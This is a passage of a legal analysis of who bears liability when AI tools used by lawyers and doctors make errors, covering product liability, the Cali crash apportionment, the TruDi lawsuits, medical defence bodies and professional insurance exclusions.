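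Vendors can therefore eliminate fabricated citations and quotations, but not yet fabricated descriptions of what a court decided. A claimant may not need to show that all fabrication was avoidable, because a reasonable alternative design only has to reduce the risk at an acceptable cost. A claimant who argues only that the vendor should have matched quotations against their sources has less to prove, and the vendor would find that argument harder to answer.

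Strict liability would also probably not compensate Farris or Howe, even if a court accepted every premise, because neither suffered physical injury or property damage. Farris had a delayed appeal and a change of lawyer, and Howe lost a fee. Austin Litle and colleagues predict a verdict against a vendor on similar facts within five years. If they are right, the verdict may well rest on one of their other theories.

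A vendor may be liable for breach of express warranty. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states have adopted for sales of goods, a seller's factual statements about a product can become promises, and a general disclaimer cannot cancel a promise that it contradicts. A vendor that advertises citations free of hallucinations could not easily disclaim that promise in its terms of service. Warranty also covers financial loss, but it mainly protects the buyer, here the law firm rather than the client. Courts may also disagree about whether an online subscription counts as goods.

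The other theory is failure to warn. Austin Litle and colleagues argue that a vendor that knows its tool's hallucination rate and still markets the tool as reliable has not adequately warned the professionals who buy it. They add that a lawyer's failure to check the output should reduce the vendor's liability, not eliminate it.

### What makers can say in reply

A maker can argue that the tool did what its description promised. If the description was "produces first drafts for a lawyer to review", a draft with errors in it is arguably what the firm bought. This is a good defense against a warranty claim but a weaker one against a design claim, because an accurate description doesn't make a dangerous product safe. It also fails if the sales material promised more than the contract did.

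Makers can also point out that professionals agreed to check the output. That agreement may help a maker against the firm that signed it, but the patient or client did not sign it, and under the Directive a contract cannot limit what the maker owes to an injured person. The agreement still has some bearing on whether the tool is defective, since a court must consider how the maker expected people to use it. A maker that relies on human checks should plan for the checks that busy professionals actually carry out.

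The seller's defence is stronger if the firm turned down a safety feature. In Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses (1999), which concerned a school bus sold without an optional reversing alarm, New York's highest court held that a seller may avoid liability for a defective design if the product is reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses. The buyer must also know the product well, know that the feature is available and be better placed than the seller to judge whether it is needed. A large law firm that declined the £2 checker after a trial might fit that description, but a sole practitioner who never noticed the setting probably would not.

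Finally, makers can argue that they disclosed the tool's limits. In the European Union, this does not excuse a defective product. The recitals state that warnings alone cannot make such a product safe, and that a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The rule in the 1998 Restatement is similar when a safer design was reasonably available. If none was, the case may depend on how good the warning was.

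### When a general warning is enough

Most American courts judge warnings by whether they were reasonable. A warning such as "AI can make mistakes, so check its answers" is probably adequate if the mistakes are spread fairly evenly and an ordinary check would reveal them. A lawyer who receives that warning and looks up the invented case in version A will find nothing and know not to cite it.

The same general warning is much less useful if the maker knows where the errors are. Suppose a tool misstates one appeal court decision in 500 but one trial court ruling in ten. A lawyer who knew this would check every trial court ruling, while one who had only the general warning might check a few citations of each kind and feel reassured. The maker could easily have passed on the figures, so leaving them out is hard to defend. The Boston University experiment, in which students warned about summaries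 checked more summaries but no more maths, suggests that specific warnings work, but only for the risk they name.

Some errors call for a warning at the moment they happen. In version B, a message reading "11 of 12 pages processed" would tell the lawyer that a page of the release was missing, which a general reminder to check the memo would not do.

A warning may also contradict what the product does. *AI Enters the Exam Room*, a blog post by the law firm Reed Smith, predicts that patients will challenge the common disclaimer that a health tool is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". If the tool asks for symptoms and replies with a likely illness and advice on whether to see a doctor, a jury may give more weight to the reply than to the disclaimer. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, also written by a law firm, raises a broader problem. The usual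 approach to warnings assumes that a product's dangers are fixed, but AI outputs are probabilistic.

A maker's duty to warn can continue after the sale. Sharkey notes that the 1998 Restatement supports a duty to warn existing customers about a substantial risk of harm to people or property that the seller discovers, or should discover, later. AI companies are well placed to give such warnings because they can see error reports from thousands of users and alert every user the same day. If a maker learned that its medical tool confuses two drugs, it could not safely wait for the next version to warn users.

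A claimant who proves that the warning was inadequate must also show that a better one would have changed what the professional did. That would be difficult on facts like those in the Pinsent Masons case, where repeated and specific warnings made no difference. It would be easier in version B, because most lawyers who saw that a page was missing would upload the document again.

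## Shared causes: dividing liability between professional and maker

Many AI harms occur because a tool produces something wrong and a professional carelessly accepts it. The harm would have been avoided if the tool had been right or the professional had been more careful. Some legal doctrines make one side bear the whole loss in such cases, while others divide it. The most useful precedent is a 1995 air crash in which trained pilots followed a computer without checking what it had selected.

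### The Cali air crash

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, along a valley about 12 miles wide. The facts appear in the Eleventh Circuit's *Piamba Cortes v. American Airlines Inc* (1999). Air traffic control offered the pilots a more direct approach, and they accepted. To direct the plane to a radio beacon called Rozo, one of them typed "R" into the flight management computer. The screen listed twelve beacons, with Romeo, about 132 miles to the north-east, at the top. He selected Romeo without verifying the choice, as pilots were required to do, and the plane turned towards the mountains.

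The crew noticed the turn and headed back west but kept descending. When a pull-up alarm sounded, they tried to climb with the speed brakes still out. The plane hit a mountain, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

Honeywell had supplied the computer, and Jeppesen the navigation database and the matching charts, which led the pilots to expect that "R" meant Rozo. Jeppesen's charts had also featured in the earlier product liability cases. American argued that Jeppesen had stored the Cali beacon in a different computer file from most beacons, according to CBS News' *Jury*. Honeywell and Jeppesen replied that the pilots could have called up the right beacon and that the mistake was the pilots' own.

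The passengers' families did not have to wait for this argument to end, because the Eleventh Circuit held that the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on international air travel, made American liable for their whole loss. The airline could not use a Florida statute to reduce what it owed by pointing to other companies' fault. It could instead bring a contribution claim, seeking to recover part of its payment from others responsible for the harm.

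American and its insurers paid about $300 million, then sought a share from Honeywell, the computer maker, and Jeppesen, the chart maker. In 2000, after a nine-week trial, a jury found that both companies had produced a defective product. It assigned 75% of the responsibility to American, 17% to Jeppesen and 8% to Honeywell. Aviation Week's *Jury Finds Jeppesen, Honeywell Partially At Fault In Cali Crash* reported that American said it agreed with the verdict. FlightGlobal reported that further hearings would settle how much the two companies had to pay, so the percentages show how the jurors divided fault rather than what anyone eventually paid.

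American Airlines' contribution claims nearly failed before trial. Florida's statute denies contribution to anyone who caused the harm intentionally ("willfully or wantonly"), and a judge had found the pilots guilty of wilful misconduct. In *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20* (1998), Judge Highsmith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida let American continue, partly because the airline was only vicariously liable for its pilots. The Eleventh Circuit later overturned the finding of wilful misconduct and sent that question back for trial. A hospital whose doctor had recklessly ignored a tool's warnings could make the same argument when seeking contribution from the tool's maker.

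One jury's percentages do not bind another, but here the makers bore a quarter of the responsibility even though the airline had clearly trained its pilots to verify their position by every available means and to stop descending if they were unsure of it. A doctor with vaguer instructions about an AI tool might expect to bear less than 75%. However, American could point to a specific fault in how a database was organised, and a patient may not be able to identify such a specific fault in a language model.

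### When one side bears the whole loss

Honeywell and Jeppesen would have paid nothing if the pilots' mistakes had counted as a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between an earlier fault and the harm. American courts generally reserve this doctrine for acts that the first wrongdoer could not reasonably have foreseen. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a later act also does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because that act was likely. A maker that leaves out a safeguard because it assumes doctors will catch the errors can hardly argue that a doctor's failure to catch one was unforeseeable.

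The doctrine is stronger when the professional knew about the problem. Suppose a maker tells a hospital that its prescribing tool confuses two drugs and supplies a correction. The hospital decides not to install it, and a year later the same error injures a patient. The maker can reasonably argue that the hospital's decision, rather than the original fault, caused the injury.

The learned intermediary doctrine, which comes from American cases on prescription drugs, gives makers a narrower defence. A manufacturer cannot easily warn every patient, and the doctor knows both the drug and the patient, so the manufacturer satisfies its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor. If the doctor ignores the warning or fails to pass it on, the patient must claim against the doctor.

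Makers of AI tools for doctors will probably rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, but it is a defence only to claims about warnings, not to claims about a design defect or a software bug that drops the page listing a patient's allergies. The maker must also share what it knows with the doctor. In Hollis v Dow Corning (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada held a breast implant manufacturer liable because it knew more about unexplained ruptures than it had told surgeons. The patient, whose implant had ruptured, did not have to prove that her surgeon would have passed on a better warning. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce cites the case as an example of liability split between doctor and supplier.

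A doctor who has received only a general reminder that AI makes mistakes knows little about the particular tool. Courts developed the learned intermediary doctrine for medicine, so it is also unclear whether it would protect the maker of a legal tool.

### One loss under different systems

The table shows how much of the loss the injured person can collect from each side if neither doctrine applies. Suppose a clinic's doctor carelessly accepts a defective tool's output, and a patient suffers a $1 million loss, made up of $600,000 in medical bills and lost earnings and $400,000 for pain and suffering. As in the Cali verdict, the user bears 75% of the responsibility. The maker and its supplier, counted as one company in the table, bear the other 25%. The table leaves out the caps that some American states place on medical damages.

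| Legal system | Most the patient can collect from the clinic | Most the patient can collect from the maker |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive | Depends on national law | $1,000,000 |
| England | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000, if the maker is liable at all |
| Massachusetts | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| California | $900,000 | $700,000 |
| Texas | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Florida | $750,000 | $250,000 |

The patient can't collect more than $1 million in total, so the differences matter mainly when one side is insolvent, uninsured or outside the court's jurisdiction. If the clinic has closed and has no insurance, a patient in Florida loses the clinic's $750,000 share, while in Massachusetts the maker has to pay it.

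Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a third party's act or omission does not reduce what the maker owes the injured person. One example in the recitals is a hacker who exploits a security flaw. A careless doctor is also a third party, so the maker pays the patient in full and then tries to recover $750,000 from the clinic under national law. The maker's liability can fall only if the patient was at fault.

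American states differ because many have cut back joint and several liability, the traditional rule that each wrongdoer owes the whole amount. Florida now limits each defendant to its own percentage of fault. Texas does the same unless a defendant bears more than half the responsibility, so the clinic in the table owes the whole amount and the maker owes only a quarter. California keeps the traditional rule for financial losses but divides compensation for pain and suffering by fault.

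Contribution between wrongdoers is a fairly recent idea. An English court rejected it in 1799, and Florida did not accept it in injury cases until 1975. Under the American model statute that Florida adopted that year, wrongdoers split a loss equally regardless of fault, so each of the three companies in the Cali case would have paid $333,333 of a $1 million loss. Florida amended its version a year later to divide losses by degree of fault, so Jeppesen's share was $170,000 per million, about half as much.

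### Contribution and non-delegable duties in England

In England, everyone who wrongfully causes the same indivisible injury owes the victim the full amount. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a defendant who has paid can claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage. The court awards whatever share it considers just and equitable given each party's responsibility, from nothing to the full amount.

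This matters most to NHS trusts, whose non-delegable duty can make them liable for a faulty tool even when they have not been careless. Much like American Airlines after the Cali crash, a trust then pays the victim first and seeks a contribution afterwards.

However, a contribution claim works only against someone who is also liable to the patient. For software that a trust uses online, the trust would probably have to prove that the developer was careless. If it cannot, it may have to bear the whole loss, unless its contract gives it another remedy.

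The trust's liability is less certain if the developer also took proper care. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises the leading case, Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), as making an organisation liable for its contractor's negligence in performing the function it outsourced. A hidden fault that no careful developer could have found might not count as negligence. The patient would then have no negligence claim against anyone, even though the tool had plainly failed.

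### Proving who caused the harm

English courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's breach. This test works well for most shared causes. If a tool wrongly clears a scan and a radiologist carelessly agrees, a correct reading by either would probably have saved the patient, so both failures are causes.

The but-for test fails when each wrongdoer can say that the harm would have happened anyway. English law can then apply the doctrine of material contribution to damage. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the doctrine applies when several parties breach their duties and contribute to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. In the taskforce's example, two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other using an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together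 push the pollution over a threshold.

Suppose two radiologists and an AI tool read a scan, and the hospital recalls the patient only if at least two of the three flag it. All three miss an obvious tumour. If only one of them had flagged it, the hospital would still have sent the patient home, so each radiologist and the tool's developer can blame the other two readers. Under the doctrine of material contribution, the patient need only show that each negligent party contributed materially to the harm. An AI system cannot itself be negligent, so the tool's miss counts only if a person or company was careless in building or choosing it.

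Courts have used material contribution mainly in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases. Clyde & Co report that the taskforce saw "no reason in principle" why it could not apply to AI. The taskforce separately considered the rule in Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), where scientists could not tell which of several asbestos exposures had caused a worker's cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for a defendant to have materially increased the risk. The taskforce thought a court might reason similarly because AI is opaque, but A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that no court has applied the rule outside personal injury. A lawyer's client would therefore find the rule hard to use.

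Missing records are likely to cause problems more often than scientific uncertainty. If evidence is missing because of a defendant's breach, English courts can view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the taskforce would extend this approach to a developer that should have recorded a tool's inputs, and to a professional who should have noted why an output seemed reliable. Experts can also run the tool again with different inputs or safeguards. But Clyde & Co warn that it may be hard to reproduce what the tool would have generated if used properly, and it will be harder still if the maker has since replaced the model.

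Contributory negligence is a separate matter because it concerns the claimant's own fault. The taskforce confirmed that it can reduce damages for AI harms but never eliminate them. Its example is a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards and that another route would avoid them. Patients who never saw the tool are unlikely to have their damages reduced for this reason, but a law firm that sues a maker over its own losses faces a much greater risk. The taskforce's examples of fault, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, include ignoring a system's warnings and "failing to intervene when errors first emerged". According to Mills & Reeve, people who use AI non-commercially are less likely to be found at fault.

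### Blaming the AI itself

In California, defendants cannot defend themselves by asserting that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, and applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm.

AB 316 only bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, neither the hospital nor the maker can blame the tool for acting on its own, but the maker can still argue that the doctor should have looked at the scan. The law does not settle how much each party should pay.

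The taskforce reached a similar position for England without legislation. According to Mandagere, the taskforce compared an autonomous AI to a child, whose limited autonomy usually does not break the chain of causation even when the child acts deliberately. It considered a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on what supervision someone exercised or should have exercised. Because the deployer may be the hospital or firm, this principle also does not settle how to divide liability between professional and maker.

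### The surgical navigation lawsuits

Two American lawsuits could test these rules on TruDi, an AI-assisted navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine-learning software to the system.

In June 2022 a surgeon in Fort Worth, Texas, used TruDi while inflating a small balloon to open Erin Ralph's sinus cavity. Her lawsuit alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" him, according to the Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. She says he injured a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and that a clot then caused a stroke. Futurism's *Cut Carotids* reports that Donna Fernihough alleges in a second suit that her carotid artery "blew" during a similar procedure and that she also had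 a stroke. One of the suits claims that TruDi was arguably safer before Acclarent added AI.

These are allegations, and neither suit appears to have produced a reported verdict or settlement by early December 2026. Bridget Bishop reports in *AI Litigation Update* that in August 2023 a Texas appeals court considered a patient's request for evidence about the AI component before she had filed a lawsuit. Integra LifeSciences now owns Acclarent.

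Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting, cites figures from the US Food and Drug Administration. Before AI was added to the device, the agency had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten patients were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. The increase justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show that the AI hurt anyone. The two periods differ in length, the figures don't include how many operations used the system, and a report can follow an injury that the device did not cause.

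If Ralph proves a defect, the defendants may still argue that the surgeon should have noticed something was wrong. Texas procedure helps them by letting a defendant ask the court to name a responsible third party whom the patient did not sue. The Becker's article *Endoscope manufacturer faces $1M lawsuit after demo explosion* describes Fujifilm trying this in an unrelated, non-AI case, where it wants to name the hospital's owner, which it accuses of negligently training and supervising an employee. Any share of responsibility that a jury assigns to such a third party can reduce what the manufacturer has to pay.

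The Cali pilots had other instruments and a clear instruction to verify their location, whereas a surgeon uses TruDi itself to check where a surgical instrument is. Blaming the surgeon would therefore require evidence that he had some other reliable sign of the error, such as anatomy that did not match the screen.

### When few professionals check

Makers can often see how people use their tools. Suppose a company's records show that radiologists accept 98% of its tool's readings within five seconds. One of those accepted readings is wrong, and the patient is injured. Whether the company can still blame the radiologist depends on what the blame is meant to achieve.

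It is unlikely to free the company from liability to the patient. The records show that the company could foresee exactly this mistake, which undermines any argument that the mistake was a superseding cause. They could also support a negligence claim. A&O Shearman report that the taskforce thinks the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, harmful and difficult for radiologists to detect. Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes for defence lawyers, acknowledges that courts have been sceptical of misuse defences when a product's design seems to encourage the reliance that its terms forbid.

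The company has a better chance of making the radiologist's employer pay a share. Under Bolitho, a common practice can still be careless. But the company must show that a reasonable radiologist would have caught the error. If even careful radiologists usually miss errors of that kind, as in some experiments on automation bias, there may be no breach and so no liability for the employer to share.

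How the company sold the tool should also affect how liability is divided. Suppose the company promises that a radiologist can review 100 scans an hour, or one every 36 seconds. If an independent reading takes four minutes, a radiologist who reads every scan independently can review only 15 an hour. If the company then blames the radiologist for skipping that reading, it is blaming its customer for working at the advertised speed. Its case would be much stronger if the tool had marked the scan at issue as uncertain and displayed a message recommending a second reading, and the radiologist had dismissed it.

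A company that studies its records and acts on them may take on more responsibility. The taskforce thought that developers who issue updates to address risks are more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman point out that this could discourage useful updates, but expect developers to have a stronger reason to issue them, since leaving a known risk alone makes both an injury and a finding of negligence more likely.

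Law firms may never get to argue over how liability is divided. In version A of the release memo, the lawyer failed to look up an invented case and the maker left out a £2 citation checker, so a court could easily find fault on both sides. But the client's loss is purely financial, so the maker probably owes the client nothing for it. If so, the firm cannot claim a contribution under the 1978 Act, because the maker is not liable for the same damage. The Florida statute is similarly limited to people who share liability for injury to a person or property. The firm would have to compensate the client in full and could recover money from the maker only under their contract.

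## Defence bodies, insurers and contracts: who pays in practice

Professionals rarely pay damages themselves. The money usually comes from an employer, a public scheme, an insurer or a defence body. Defence bodies are organisations, usually owned by their members, that advise professionals and meet or defend claims against them. Each of these payers has rules about which AI harms it will cover, and a software contract can then shift the cost to another party. Because most claims settle, these rules and contracts often matter more than how a court would have ruled on user error or product defects.

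### Discretionary cover and insurance

The Medical Protection Society, now trading as Medical Protection, has more than 300,000 members in countries including the UK, Ireland, South Africa and New Zealand. A member who receives a negligence claim can ask it to supply lawyers, find experts and pay any settlement. It also helps with complaints, inquests and disciplinary proceedings.

This help is discretionary. Members have a right to ask for it and to have the request considered, but the defence body does not promise to pay. An insurer does promise to pay, under a policy that sets out which losses it covers and up to what limit, and the policyholder can sue if the insurer wrongly refuses. Discretion can help a doctor, because a defence body may choose to assist with a new kind of claim that no insurer foresaw when writing its policies. It can also leave patients without compensation. Ian Paterson,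 an English breast surgeon, wounded patients with needless operations, and his defence body used its discretion to withhold cover.

Two other British bodies, the Medical Defence Union (MDU) and the Medical and Dental Defence Union of Scotland (MDDUS), also offer discretionary cover, as does the Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA). Avant, an Australian defence body, sells insurance instead. Australian law has required doctors' cover to be insurance since 2003, after the country's largest defence body went into provisional liquidation. An Avant member who disputes a decision about an AI claim can argue over the policy's wording, whereas a Medical Protection member has to persuade the society to use its discretion.

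### Two imaginary patients

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (June 2026) argues that doctors could end up liable for faults in software they neither built nor fully understand, and illustrates the risk with two hypothetical cases.

In the first case, a 69-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, for an irregular heartbeat. She reports a recent short bout of diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system that helps set warfarin doses receives her latest blood tests and wrongly recommends a higher dose, and her GP follows the recommendation. A week later she is in hospital with a gastrointestinal bleed that requires surgery and intensive care. She then claims against the GP.

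Medical Protection accepts that the GP remains responsible for the prescription but says the developer should be liable too. Much depends on whether anyone told the system about the patient's diarrhoea and vomiting, which can strengthen warfarin's effect, and the paper doesn't say. If the GP knew about the illness and the system had only the blood tests, this looks like user error, because what the GP knew should have raised a doubt about the dose. If the system had all the information and still got the dose wrong, a defect is easier to argue, though the GP may have been careless as well.

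The second patient is a 64-year-old man with a three-month cough, whose GP sends him for a chest X-ray to rule out cancer. An AI tool screens the image and highlights nothing. The radiologist, reassured, notices that the root of the right lung looks prominent but attributes it to a harmless change in the aorta. The GP treats the man for reflux. Six months later, scans show lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and he dies within months. A review of the first X-ray finds an abnormality that should have prompted further tests.

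The paper concludes that both the radiologist and the developer should have been liable, because the AI's analysis was wrong. The claim against the radiologist is plausible, since the radiologist saw something unusual and explained it away. But one missed tumour does not prove that the tool was defective, so the man's family would need evidence of its error rate.

The doctors might not pay anything in either case. In England, a state-backed scheme has covered negligence claims over GPs' NHS work since April 2019, and NHS trusts answer for the radiologists they employ. In *“Widening gulf” between AI and the law* (2026), Medical Protection's press release about the paper, deputy medical director Sarah Townley says the cost would fall on the NHS and on clinicians in private practice who indemnify or insure themselves. It is for those private clinicians that a defence body might have to pay damages.

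### The liability sink

Medical Protection warns that doctors could become "liability sinks", people who absorb the liability when a system fails despite having little control over it. In 2024, Tom Lawton and colleagues applied the term to clinicians using AI.

The argument is that the maker decides how the tool works, how to test it and when to change it, while the doctor sees only an output. But the doctor signs the prescription, and the patient knows the doctor's name. The patient probably can't use the Consumer Protection Act 1987 against the maker of online software, and would struggle to prove what had gone wrong inside it. So the patient sues the doctor, who already risked blame whether or not they followed the tool. The maker never has to explain the fault, which Medical Protection considers a risk to patient safety.

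It proposes classifying AI systems as products subject to strict liability, through a British version of the EU Product Liability Directive. It expects that doctors would adopt AI more readily, makers would have a stronger incentive to build safe tools, responsibility would be divided more fairly, and the NHS and clinicians would have some protection against the cost of claims. The Law Commission's provisional proposals of October 2026 would meet much of this demand, since they treat software as a product.

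Medical Protection may overstate the legal danger when it warns that a doctor could be "wholly liable" for following a bad suggestion. A doctor who took reasonable care has a defence, however bad the suggestion was. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose statement appeared a month after Medical Protection's paper, also thought the developer of a narrowly targeted application likely to be liable in negligence, and a warfarin calculator is very narrowly targeted. The practical danger is greater, because fighting a claim takes years and the developer is a less likely target. NHS Resolution, which manages negligence claims against the NHS in England, says in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that patients are "far more likely" to pursue the NHS organisation that treated them than the developer.

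Under strict liability, careless doctors would still face these claims, but the patient could also sue the maker. Whoever paid damages on the doctor's behalf could then seek a contribution from the maker. In the Cali case, the airline still bore 75% of the responsibility.

The reform would make a bigger difference when the doctor was careful. If the GP in the warfarin case had entered the illness, checked the dose against the usual guidance and reasonably accepted it, the woman would have no good claim against the GP. Without strict liability, she would have to prove that the developer was careless. Uncompensated patients are therefore a stronger reason for reform than unfairly treated doctors.

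Medical Protection has a financial interest in the outcome, because it pays less in claims if makers pay more. It also has no real case to cite. It explains that negligence claims take years to emerge, so the number and nature of claims from the current growth in AI use will stay unknown for some time. These points don't refute its argument, but they are reasons not to treat the two stories as evidence of how often doctors are left to pay.

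The paper also repeats a suggestion that, until the law changes, AI tools should give clinicians information rather than recommendations. The suggestion comes from a 2025 white paper that the society's charitable foundation produced with the University of York and others. A warfarin tool might display the patient's recent illness and the trend in her blood tests, and leave the dose to the GP. This would reduce the temptation to accept a bad recommendation, but it would also save less time and make the GP even more clearly responsible for the dose.

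### What Medical Protection will cover

Medical Protection's *New position* (2025), published six months before the paper and updated in April 2026, offers members help with claims and other matters arising from AI as long as a human remains the decision-maker. The table applies its rules to invented examples.

| Situation | Can the member get help? |
|---|---|
| A GP considers and accepts an AI tool's warfarin dose | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
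| A dermatologist relies on AI to treat a heart condition | No, because this is outside the doctor's usual practice |
| A clinic lets AI renew prescriptions that no clinician oversees | No, because the system is fully autonomous |
| A doctor designs a diagnostic app and sells it to clinics | No, for claims about the app's design or sale |
| An AI note-taking tool leaks patient records | No, for claims or fines over the leak |
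| A surgeon operates a robot on a patient in another city | No, because surgeon, robot and patient must be in the same place |

Members must also follow national rules and guidance on AI, and should have clear policies on its use, including when to ask for a patient's consent. A doctor who writes an expert report for a court case must tell the instructing solicitor if AI helped to produce it.

The requirement for a human decision-maker leaves room for dispute. A doctor who approves 400 AI-suggested renewals in ten minutes has final authority over each one but spends a second and a half on it. Medical Protection's position does not set a minimum amount of attention, so the organisation would have to decide whether this counts as oversight.

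The exclusion for product liability could cause more trouble. It applies to claims about an AI system's design, build or distribution, including "any claims arising from failure, defects, or technical limitations of the systems". Read broadly, those words would exclude the GP in the society's own warfarin case, whose patient bled after a system gave unsafe advice. A narrower reading, in which the exclusion applies only when somebody sues a member as a maker or seller, better fits the rest of the exclusion's wording and the society's general offer of help with AI claims. That offer would be of little use if it didn't apply whenever the AI was wrong.

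If the exclusion is read broadly, members would have a reason to avoid blaming the tool. A doctor who says the software was faulty makes the exclusion more likely to apply. Saying "I used my own judgement" keeps the claim within the cover, but the doctor then accepts responsibility for the decision. The society could remove the problem by stating that the exclusion does not affect claims about a member's clinical care.

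### How the NHS scheme differs

NHS Resolution is more generous to staff. Its schemes cover the full range of NHS clinical services, whether or not they use AI. If a nurse uses a chatbot that the hospital never approved, the cover still applies as long as the nurse was caring for NHS patients in the course of employment. Pilot projects also qualify if they involve the diagnosis, treatment or care of the organisation's NHS patients. The schemes do not pay the cost of defending criminal charges of gross negligence.

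The difference follows from what each organisation is for. Medical Protection spends members' subscriptions and can refuse risks it considers too great. NHS Resolution handles liabilities that the public would have to pay for anyway, and refusing cover for a nurse's use of an unapproved chatbot would not remove the hospital's liability to the patient.

NHS Resolution therefore concentrates on recovering money from manufacturers. It tells NHS organisations to write contracts that require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover and that set out clearly how to recover money after a claim. An organisation that agrees to carry the risk itself may face additional liability. NHS Resolution also warns that product liability law may not cover delayed harm. This is a particular worry for screening tools, because a missed cancer can take years to become apparent. Claims under the 1987 Act generally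 expire ten years after the product was supplied, even if nobody could have discovered the harm sooner.

Good records also help an organisation recover its losses. The guidance asks organisations to log which tools and versions they were using at any time, how staff considered the outputs, and why they followed or overrode a recommendation. Without the version number, a hospital might be unable to show that an error came from the maker's update rather than its own staff.

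### The American Medical Association's proposals

Medical Protection wants patients to be able to sue the makers of AI tools as well as doctors. The American Medical Association, the largest American physicians' group, also wants laws that would protect some doctors from liability altogether.

In an October 2026 issue brief, the AMA gave separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It argued that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when so much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control. According to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), the underlying principle is that accountability should rest with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the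 harm.

In November the AMA turned this into a request for federal and state legislation. As Bettelheim describes the policy, it would:

- protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it still injures a patient;
- require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data;
- make hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible for harmful errors if they required doctors to use the product.

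In one of the AMA's examples, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor cannot verify its inputs. This resembles version B of the release memo, where the lawyer cannot tell that the tool has dropped a page. The doctor's inability to check is a good reason to protect them, but negligence law already does so if no reasonable doctor would have noticed the problem.

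The effect of such a law would depend mostly on what "as intended" means. Makers generally intend doctors to check the output. If the instructions say that a doctor must review every recommendation independently, a doctor who skips the review is not using the tool as intended and loses the protection. Makers could then narrow the protection by writing stricter instructions. If a legislature instead protected doctors who relied on the tool without checking, it would protect the carelessness that patients now sue over.

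Shielding doctors from claims could also leave patients worse off than under Medical Protection's plan. Compulsory insurance ensures that a maker can pay, but the patient must still prove that the maker is liable. A patient who cannot show a defect and can no longer sue the doctor gets no compensation.

The AMA represents doctors and, like Medical Protection, has an obvious interest in who is held liable. It also opposed the liability section of a federal rule proposed in 2022 on discrimination by clinical algorithms. The final rule required physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such discrimination.

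Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference that health systems and the leading AI labs were in a "standoff" over who would control AI agents and take responsibility for them, Tanner reports. For now, he said, the health system is usually liable. He saw a possible sign of change in Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, which has bought malpractice insurance. Such insurance is unusual for a software company, but one policy is weak evidence of a trend.

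### Lawyers' insurance and AI exclusions

Lawyers' cover depends heavily on where they practise. The Solicitors Regulation Authority requires law firms in England and Wales to buy insurance on minimum terms, for at least £2 million or £3 million a claim depending on the firm's structure. Insurers can exclude only the risks that those terms allow. A firm that loses a client's money by citing an invented case should therefore have cover for the client's claim, less the agreed excess.

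Most American states do not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, although Oregon does. A client in a state without this requirement could prove that a lawyer carelessly relied on AI and then find that the lawyer has no insurance and few assets. American policies also commonly exclude fines, court sanctions and the return of fees. A policy with those exclusions would not have replaced the fee Steven Howe lost in Farris.

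Some commercial insurers have started to exclude AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. These policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and often exclude professional services, so Verisk's wording matters more to businesses that make or deploy AI than to a lawyer giving advice.

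An absolute AI exclusion in a professional policy is much more dangerous, because it applies to every claim connected with the use of AI, no matter who was at fault. Suppose a financial adviser asks an AI tool to draft a report on a client's pension. The draft states a tax rule correctly, but the adviser misreads it and changes the figure, and the client loses £50,000. Although the mistake was entirely the adviser's, the insurer may refuse to pay, and the client may have to recover the money from the adviser personally.

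A careless adviser usually harms a few clients, but a fault in a popular AI model could produce thousands of claims in the same month. An insurer cannot spread that risk by signing up more customers who use the same model. Even so, in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when AI tools perform badly.

### Vendor contracts

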